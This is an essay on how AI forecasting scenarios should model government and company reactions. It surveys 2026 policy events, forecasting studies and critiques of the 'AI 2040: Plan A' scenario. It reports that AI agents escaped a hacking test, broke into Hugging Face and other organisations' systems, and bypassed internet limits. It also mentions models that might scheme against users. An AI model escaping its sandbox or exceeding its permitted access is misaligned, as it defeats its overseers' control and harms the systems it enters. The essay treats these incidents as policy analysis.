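Several facts about American institutions in 2026 could support such an explanation. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.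 Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the office might soften their findings to please the industry. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, some of their incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). These facts make a late or weak response believable, but not a complete lack of response.

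### Forecasts of how governments would react

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, held a two-day workshop to quantify such reactions. Teams of professional forecasters and AI specialists estimated how likely a policy was with and without a warning event, and how likely later developments were with and without a policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median estimates.

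| Outcome | Condition | If it holds | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US restricts compute for training by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | The US stops models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces (APIs) | 67% | 90% |
| The same | The US does this and also bans the open release of powerful models | 60% | 90% |
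| More than 10 developers are at the frontier in 2030 | The US restricts compute | 68% | 51% |

These numbers are rough. The workshop had around 20 participants, and each question got only five or six answers on average, so one person changing their mind could noticeably move a median. Aldred rates the forecasts' resilience as only low to moderate.

The first row supports both Schubert and his critics. A catastrophe triples the chance of restrictions, but only to 30%. One reason may be that the workshop set a low bar for a "moderate" catastrophe. It only had to cause a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and participants gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2030. In a scenario with a much worse event, governments would probably react more strongly than the 30% suggests.

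Participants thought most policies were unlikely without such an event. They gave a 15% chance of American compute restrictions by 2027 and a 16% chance that the United States and China would agree by 2030 to open their large training runs to each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied which events would change people's minds about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question's value of information is the size of that change multiplied by the event's likelihood, so an event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

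The study compared a set of questions with popular ones from forecasting platforms. The top question in the set was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, while a platform question about compute restrictions scored 0.13%. Because the top question combines a disaster with a failed response, its score doesn't show how much each part contributes. Still, it suggests that these forecasters would learn a lot from seeing how society reacts to harm.

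Compute restrictions could have scored low even if the superforecasters thought they would be useful. The superforecasters may have considered restrictions very unlikely. Or they may have thought that governments would restrict compute only if AI had become frightening, in which case the greater danger from AI would offset much of the policy's benefit.

### Why two conditional forecasts don't give the effect of a law

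The same problem affects the workshop's numbers. Its participants put the chance of agents improving themselves at 90% without restrictions on APIs and 67% with them. Some of that 23-point gap may be due to whatever led to the restrictions, though Aldred treats it as a sign that the policy could have a high impact. Participants gave such restrictions only a 7% chance by 2027. A country that passes so unlikely a law has probably had a serious scare or has unusually cautious leaders, and either could make AI companies more careful even without the law.

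An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something alarms the country. If it does, companies become more careful, and the chance of self-improvement is 70% instead of 94% if there are no legal restrictions. Restrictions lower the chance by 10 percentage points in either case. Congress passes them 25% of the time if the country is alarmed and 2.5% of the time if it isn't.

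The overall chance of a law is then 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 2.5%, or 7%, as in the workshop. In about 71% of the cases with a law the country is alarmed, compared with 16% of those without one. The forecasts come out as follows:

- with the law: 0.71 × 60% + 0.29 × 84% ≈ 67%
- without the law: 0.16 × 70% + 0.84 × 94% ≈ 90%

These are the workshop's figures, but the law accounts for only 10 points of the 23-point difference in risk, and the alarm accounts for the other 13. An author who imposes the law on an unalarmed country, as an intervention, should therefore lower the risk by only 10 points.

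The bias can also run the other way. If governments pass laws mainly when AI is most dangerous, a useful law may look useless because risk is high wherever the law exists. Sometimes causation runs in both directions. On Metaculus, 52 forecasters put the chance of American compute restrictions before 2050 at 30% if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 and 15% if it doesn't. Very capable AI could provoke restrictions, but early restrictions could also keep AI from matching human intelligence by 2040. The gap between 30% and 15% combines the two effects, and separating them would require further questions.

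### What governments and companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 test whether institutions would fail to react to advances in AI, and in June the US government acted very quickly. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*), but it switched the models off for all customers. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the government that users could get around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed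 to look for security risks and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee in late November.

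The companies moved faster than Congress. In August, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

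On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, although Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Four days later, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, as WPXI reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. In October a White House task force started work on a 120-day schedule and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

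By then, the European Commission had new powers, in force since 2 August, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

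In an exit poll after the November elections, 56% of American voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). AI 2027's prediction about public concern was about the share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem, so these results don't confirm it. But they make a scenario with an indifferent public hard to defend. Limits on data centres could also reduce the supply of compute, so an author can't treat public opinion and compute as independent of each other.

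On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The table sorts the main measures by legal force and by whether they follow a timetable or react to events.

| | On a timetable | In reaction to events |
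|---|---|---|
| Binding | California's safety and incident-reporting law (January 2026); the Commission's powers over general-purpose models (August 2026); EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent (December 2026); New York's RAISE Act (January 2027); yearly audits in Illinois (from 2028) | Export-control order against Anthropic (June); American rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad (November) |
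| Voluntary | Auditors and internal standards under the White House accord (December 2026 and January 2027) | Company pauses (August and September); US–China incident channel (September); the accord itself (September) |
| Proposed | None | AI Kill Switch Act (July) and three broader bills in Congress (latest versions in November and December) |

The state laws in the table come from *United States*, where Tam notes that the federal bills have not yet become law. The Commission's requests for information belong in both columns because the Commission was responding to the incidents, but with a power that had taken effect on a timetable. If the agents had escaped a year earlier, the Commission could not yet have fined the companies.

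Both binding reactions in the table relied on export controls, which the US government already had. No new federal law on AI safety followed within five months of the incidents, but the government still issued the order against Anthropic. Even an author who expects Congress to be slow should therefore start by listing the powers that each government already has, since officials can use those within days.

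A legal power may still not cover the event in a scenario. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Some lawyers make the same objection to the Commission's inquiry, because the EU's AI Act largely exempts testing before release. A Commission official replied that the law applies once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A scenario in which the EU fines a developer for such an escape must therefore assume that courts would accept this reading.

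Governments and companies noticed the danger and responded mostly with inquiries and promises. But the 2026 incidents did limited damage, so they provide little evidence of what would follow a disaster that killed many people.

### When the rules may stay as they are

A scenario that supposes a new policy can't leave law and government unchanged. A law needs a majority to pass it and officials to enforce it, and it often takes effect some time after it passes. One example is the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the current bills according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, allow the government to block dangerous models, and let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months.

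If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of it would therefore apply only from January 2029. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. The author would also have to explain how the bill became law. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump opposes rules that would "stifle" the technology. The new Democratic majorities have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but overriding a veto would take 67 and 290 votes if everyone votes. Either Trump would have to change his mind or many Republicans would have to vote to override him, and whatever caused that would probably affect AI companies too.

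The rules in a scenario also have to change when it runs past the date an enacted law takes effect. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EU rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For a scenario set in 2028, "today's law" should mean the law already enacted for 2028, not the rules in force when the author is writing. Legislators can move these dates, as the EU did when it postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, but a second postponement would be an additional assumption in the scenario.

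If a scenario includes a kind of event that has already drawn a response, the author needs a reason to leave out a similar response. After 2026, such events include agents breaking out of tests and models helping users find weaknesses in software. The response should be proportionate to the precedent. Another escape with little damage makes more inquiries and another company pause likely, but it isn't enough to produce an agreed slowdown between the United States and China. The incident channel the two countries set up is a much smaller step, and Trump and Xi's November agreement that humans must take part in military decisions was not recorded in a written statement.

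Finally, an author should check whether anyone in the story fails to use an obvious remedy. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model, the Commerce Department can order a company to cut off foreign users, and a company can stop its own training. If none of them acts as the danger grows, the author has to explain why. Schubert's conditions suggest several possible reasons. Officials may not know about the danger, since even some developers didn't know what their agents had done. They may also fear that a rival will take the lead, or the danger may grow faster than they can act. But the reason has to fit the rest of the story. If a government acted within days over a flaw in a model's safeguards, the slowness of governments can't by itself explain why it ignores a much larger danger for a year.

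When none of this applies, the rules may stay as they are. This mostly limits the author to short periods without dramatic events. Someone testing a proposed policy may also deliberately hold the rest of government fixed, as GO-Science did with British policy, provided nobody reads the result as a forecast.

A story might run from December 2026 to June 2027 and have one developer's agents break into ten companies during tests. Its author could reasonably leave federal law on AI safety unchanged, because Congress moves slowly and the new bills would take a long time to apply. But New York's law would be in force, the developer would have an outside auditor or would have broken a public promise to hire one, and both the Commission and the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to act. If the story ran to the end of 2029, the author would also have to include the EU's high-risk rules,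 the audits in Illinois and a new American president, and decide whether any of the bills in Congress had passed.

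## A scenario that changes the whole regime: AI 2040

A scenario that runs to 2040 can keep much less of today's world than one that stops in 2029. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, it also leads the two countries to take control of the world's AI chips, companies to publish their research, AI to take over most work, and Americans to live largely on a payment from their government.

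In *AI 2040*, the authors stipulate that America makes wise choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and tries to thwart America when it would benefit from doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains this unusual rule in *Introducing Plan A*. The plan is a recommendation, but AI Futures Project presents the effects of adopting it as predictions.

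In Pearl's terms, AI 2040 intervenes on American policy and lets everything else respond. But the scenario needs more than one intervention, because America has to propose the deal, let Chinese companies catch up, restrain its own economy, pay its citizens, and still support all of this after the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election independently had an 80% chance of producing a government that supports the deal, the chance that both would do so would be 64%. These odds matter for predicting whether the plan will happen, but not for working out what it would achieve if it did.

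AI 2040 explains why America changes its mind. Several shocks of the kind Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced convince the government that it can't control AI while the race continues. China has similar fears and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. AI 2040 therefore doesn't need to stipulate China's consent.

### What the deal requires

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Most of the changes below follow from that condition.

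| Change | What the scenario assumes | What would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control of new chips | The few companies that can design or make AI chips, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC, supply only licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors | New chips would soon make any count of the old ones useless |
| Inventory of existing chips | Investigators locate 98.5% of them. Large data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest | Either country could train a dangerous AI on chips that nobody had counted |
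| Inspected data centres | Both countries move their chips to licensed sites that the other can audit | Each would know where the other's chips were but not what they were doing |
| Mutual vulnerability | Each country could destroy the other's AI data centres | Inspectors might catch a cheat, but nobody could stop it quickly |
| Published research | Companies disclose their AI research to the public | One company could get far ahead in secret, even on licensed chips |
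| A shared ceiling on capability | Both countries raise it together, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s | Companies would race to superintelligence in front of the inspectors |
| Limits on economic growth | AI-driven industry stays in special zones that all the parties monitor | The country that grew faster could overpower the other |
| A citizens' dividend | The government shares out income from AI and robots | Most Americans would lose their wages and get nothing in return |

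Alexander uses an example to defend the growth limits, which may look excessive. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. China would have little reason to honour a deal about data centres while it fell that far behind in everything else.

The changes also have to come in a workable order. Alexander thinks the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so a deal signed in 2029 needs either earlier preparation or a stopgap. The scenario uses a stopgap in which developers stop work on new models but keep running the old ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

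Other countries join later, accepting the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI, and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture and not a strict necessity, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. That seems right for chips but less so for research, because by the 2030s dozens of companies around the world have caught up with the leaders, and their governments have to enforce the ceiling too.

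### Hidden chips and published research

AI 2040 assumes that China hides as many chips as it can, which leaves about 1.5% of its stock outside the inspected sites. Alexander reports the scenario's estimate that a covert project on those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be an AI 2040 author adds that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal AI systems for its research, because inspectors monitor how people use them.

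A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In the group's earlier timelines model, ten times less compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times less productive, so 30 times less makes it almost four times less productive. If algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the covert project would improve them only about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would need about ten years to make up for a 30-fold shortage of training compute and match what the leading developers could do in 2029.

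But this assumes that the project has to find every improvement itself, and in AI 2040 legal researchers publish theirs. If published algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, the covert project could copy them and close the gap in under three years. Publishing research is therefore safe only if somebody also slows the research down. An author who added transparency to the scenario but left algorithmic progress on its old trend would undermine the chip inventory, even with the chips unchanged.

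AI 2040 slows algorithmic progress, and publication is supposed to provide part of the slowdown, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can copy at once. Critics replied that companies still benefit from being first, and that researchers like to publish, so openness might even attract more of them. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found the second argument compelling. According to a comment under the announcement by AI Futures Project, he said on a podcast that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulators. This concession makes the plan depend more on how well officials can judge new research.

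Another commenter wanted secrecy instead of transparency. The commenter argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers freely sharing their discoveries, with Google's publication of the Transformer as the best-known example. The commenter therefore proposed letting only researchers with security clearance learn about advanced methods, and making it a crime to share them. The United States and China would station officials in each other's laboratories to make sure neither side cheated.

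That would probably slow research more than publication does. But someone else in the discussion pointed out that if those laboratories found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing. The deal would then depend on trust, which the two countries don't have. One author replied that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. A secret version of the plan could work only if both governments feared the technology too much to use it, even if they could get away with it.

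### An economy that doubles every year

Even with AI slowed down, the economy in AI 2040 roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. ITmedia reports that AI replaces about 85% of labour in the scenario in 2035.

The two figures for work are consistent. About 60% of American adults have a job today, so if people kept only 15% of the present work, about 9% of adults could do it.

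Growth is harder to reconcile with them. If every product still needed as much of that human work as it does now, 9% of adults could support only today's output, however productive the machines were. For output to double year after year, AI and robots must make more and more with hardly any human help. The growth figure therefore depends mainly on whether the last 15% of the work holds back the rest.

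The size of the dividend is a separate problem. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubles every year would grow only fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $540 trillion a year, or 18 times the country's present output. ITmedia's figure of around $1 million has the same problem.

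Alexander explains that the government ties the dividend to compute, and that the amounts allow for an extreme fall in prices. This may explain the gap, since a payment could buy vastly more of whatever AI makes cheap but not much more of other things, such as land in a popular city. If so, the $1.6 million isn't comparable to today's salaries and can't be used to check the growth rate.

The dividend also affects interest rates, because it gives every saver a share of the growth. The formula used earlier, with the same values, implies a real interest rate of about 101% when yearly growth is 100%. A data centre that takes five years to pay off would have to return about $33 for each dollar invested. It might do so in an economy growing that fast, but nobody could finance it on today's terms.

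In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) finds the economic argument weak and suggests that one absurd premise is enough to discredit a whole scenario. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi also thinks the scenario is too optimistic about the economy, but he expects the plan to work even if the economic effects are much smaller.

Zvi is right about much of it. The chip inventory and the inspections would work just as well if the economy grew by 5% a year, and people who kept their jobs wouldn't need such a large dividend. But the plan would be less appealing. Alexander expects to win over people who want faster progress by offering them triple-digit growth and a cure for cancer by 2035. With modest growth there would be less to share, and both governments would have more reason to ask what they had given up.

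### Restricting compute instead

AI 2040 lets compute grow under inspection and holds algorithms back. The obvious danger is that if somebody finds a much better algorithm, an enormous stock of chips will be ready to run it. One commenter noted this danger while arguing for the opposite view.

In a variant called Plan A*, governments do the reverse. They heavily restrict the supply of compute and let researchers carry on, expecting progress to slow because experiments need chips. The commenter who proposed it thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Its advantage is that officials can count chips, whereas they have to interpret research.

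Whether it would delay superintelligence that long depends partly on when it starts. The deal in AI 2040 comes in 2029, and in the simulation described earlier, halting compute growth at the start of that year delayed superintelligence by only about four years. On that estimate, Plan A* would have to shrink the stock of chips, not just stop its growth.

Another commenter proposed doing exactly that. Both countries would destroy many of their chips, along with the factories and the machines that make them, and disperse the engineers. If the deal later collapsed, nobody could restart the race for 10 to 20 years. This answers the main worry behind AI 2040's timetable, which is that agreements between rivals don't last. (Alexander mentions the nuclear treaties START and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted little more than two years.)

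In one reply, the authors accept that this might be as good as Plan A, or better, but they see a new weakness. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage in a world full of inspected data centres, but it might support the most powerful AI project on Earth if the rest of the world has destroyed its chips. By 2040, that project could have made algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be within a few years of automating its own research.

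The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that spies would probably find the project, that its chips would wear out after about five years, and that even a clever AI would have no robot economy to take over. Both sides are talking about the same chips, but how dangerous those chips are depends on what the rest of the world still has. An author therefore can't carry over AI 2040's estimate for a covert project to a scenario with a different policy on compute.

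The author also can't assume that investors will wait calmly. The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one that destroying the chip industry would cause, because investors couldn't be sure the pause would end. Somebody replied that investors might equally expect it to end soon. Either way, share prices would move on the day of the announcement, years before the dividend or the growth.

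The draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a limit well below what was used to train today's leading models. It would also require monitoring of runs above 10^22 calculations and supervision of computing clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Fixed limits of this kind become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, a run of 10^24 calculations five years from now would achieve what takes about 5 × 10^26 today. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Like AI 2040, it has to control both compute and algorithms, but it stops their advance, whereas AI 2040 lets them advance slowly.

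That difference determines how much of the economy an author has to rewrite. Under the treaty, people keep using roughly the AI they have now. Growth might rise somewhat as companies adopt it, but nothing would make output double every year, and most people would still work for a living. The treaty restricts technology more drastically than AI 2040's deal does, but it leaves more of today's background conditions unchanged. It might also attract people who don't fear superintelligence but worry about unemployment or misuse.

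Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, have since made a much smaller proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want AI companies to log how they use their compute, so that outsiders can check whether the companies are using a smaller share of it to make AI more capable. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers. They think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

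This needs no worldwide chip inventory and no dividend, so an author could add it to a scenario and leave most of the background unchanged. But it doesn't slow AI for long. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 20% of it would be as much compute as the original 66% in less than two years. The company would have to keep lowering the share, or somebody would have to limit the total, which would require something closer to the larger deal.

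### Unlikely or inconsistent?

Semafor's *View* compares AI 2040 to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. That is probably a fair description of AI 2040 as a forecast. As of August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 17% chance that both countries would be party to one by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 36% by 2040. Almost any treaty that controls or monitors AI development would count, so a deal as demanding as AI 2040's must be considerably less likely.

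None of this makes the scenario incoherent. AI Futures Project claims only that Plan A is "the least bad plan we currently know of". Zvi adds that some unlikely things always happen, so a story without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

Friedman's objection is harder to classify. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington would refuse the deal for the same reasons China would want it. China would get access to American algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment.

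AI Futures Project has a partial answer. It doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, and it thinks the race would probably end with nobody in control of the AI. On that view, Washington would be giving up very little. But the smaller the lead, the less China gains from an enforced tie. That gain was one of China's reasons for signing, so fear of losing control has to persuade both governments.

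The story is consistent if both sides are that frightened, so Friedman's point is about how likely the supposition is, not whether the rest follows from it. His point still limits what the exercise can prove. If bargaining over power is the hardest part of such a deal, stipulating that America accepts the terms leaves that part untested. A version in which America bargained as selfishly as China would better test whether any agreement is possible.

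The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected that the deal lacks decision procedures, and this objection does concern the scenario's coherence. AI 2040 has both countries raise the ceiling together, but that is an outcome, not a procedure for reaching it. Somebody has to decide when a model is too capable and what happens if the two governments disagree.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement described how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time they ask India for details, European and American companies have copied the method. Later tests suggest that it may make AI more inclined to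 scheme against its users, but the president now has to persuade several other leaders to give up a method their companies already use in products they sell.

Every government in this scenario wants the deal to work. The commenter thinks regulators would slow algorithmic progress at most twofold and the countries most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. AI assistants might help the officials, as the commenter admits, but they wouldn't settle who has the final say. This matters a great deal after Dean's concession, because if regulators can't restrain algorithmic progress, the published research also helps whoever has the hidden chips.

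The AI policy researcher Séb Krier complained more broadly that so much detail gives a false sense of coherence. A reader who finds an answer to every question may assume that the answers fit together. The authors replied that writing the story exposed inconsistent ideas, which they had to drop. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, argues that rival proposals are more likely to contain hidden contradictions because nobody has worked through them concretely.

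Both are right, but about different readers. Detail helps readers who check it. The problem with published research and the mismatch between the dividend and the growth rate are visible only because AI 2040 is specific. But detail can mislead people who only read the story, and the authors could remove only the contradictions they noticed. A consistency matrix for the main conditions would help by showing readers which combinations the authors had considered.

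One of the best objections to AI 2040's coherence is that human intelligence stays about the same, even though up to billions of AI systems as able as the best human experts work on every branch of science in the 2030s and cure many diseases. A commenter asked what had happened to brain implants, gene editing and attempts to emulate a brain on a computer, any of which might transform society before superintelligence arrives.

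Kokotajlo's side of the discussion replied that brain implants probably won't make people much smarter, and that raising the intelligence of whole populations would take at least 40 years even if everything went quickly, because parents would want to see the first children grow up before doing the same. The second reply is convincing for genetic changes to embryos. A child born in 2033 would be seven in 2040, so the scenario can leave that technology out.

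It doesn't cover changes to adults. A co-author of a well-known proposal for editing adults' genes said in the discussion that the proposal had been far too optimistic and wouldn't work without big breakthroughs in editing genes and delivering the changes to the brain. That is a good reason to leave adult gene editing out of a scenario set in 2028. But by 2035, AI 2040 has millions of expert-level systems looking for such breakthroughs, and it would need to explain why they find a cure for cancer but not a way to edit adults' genes.
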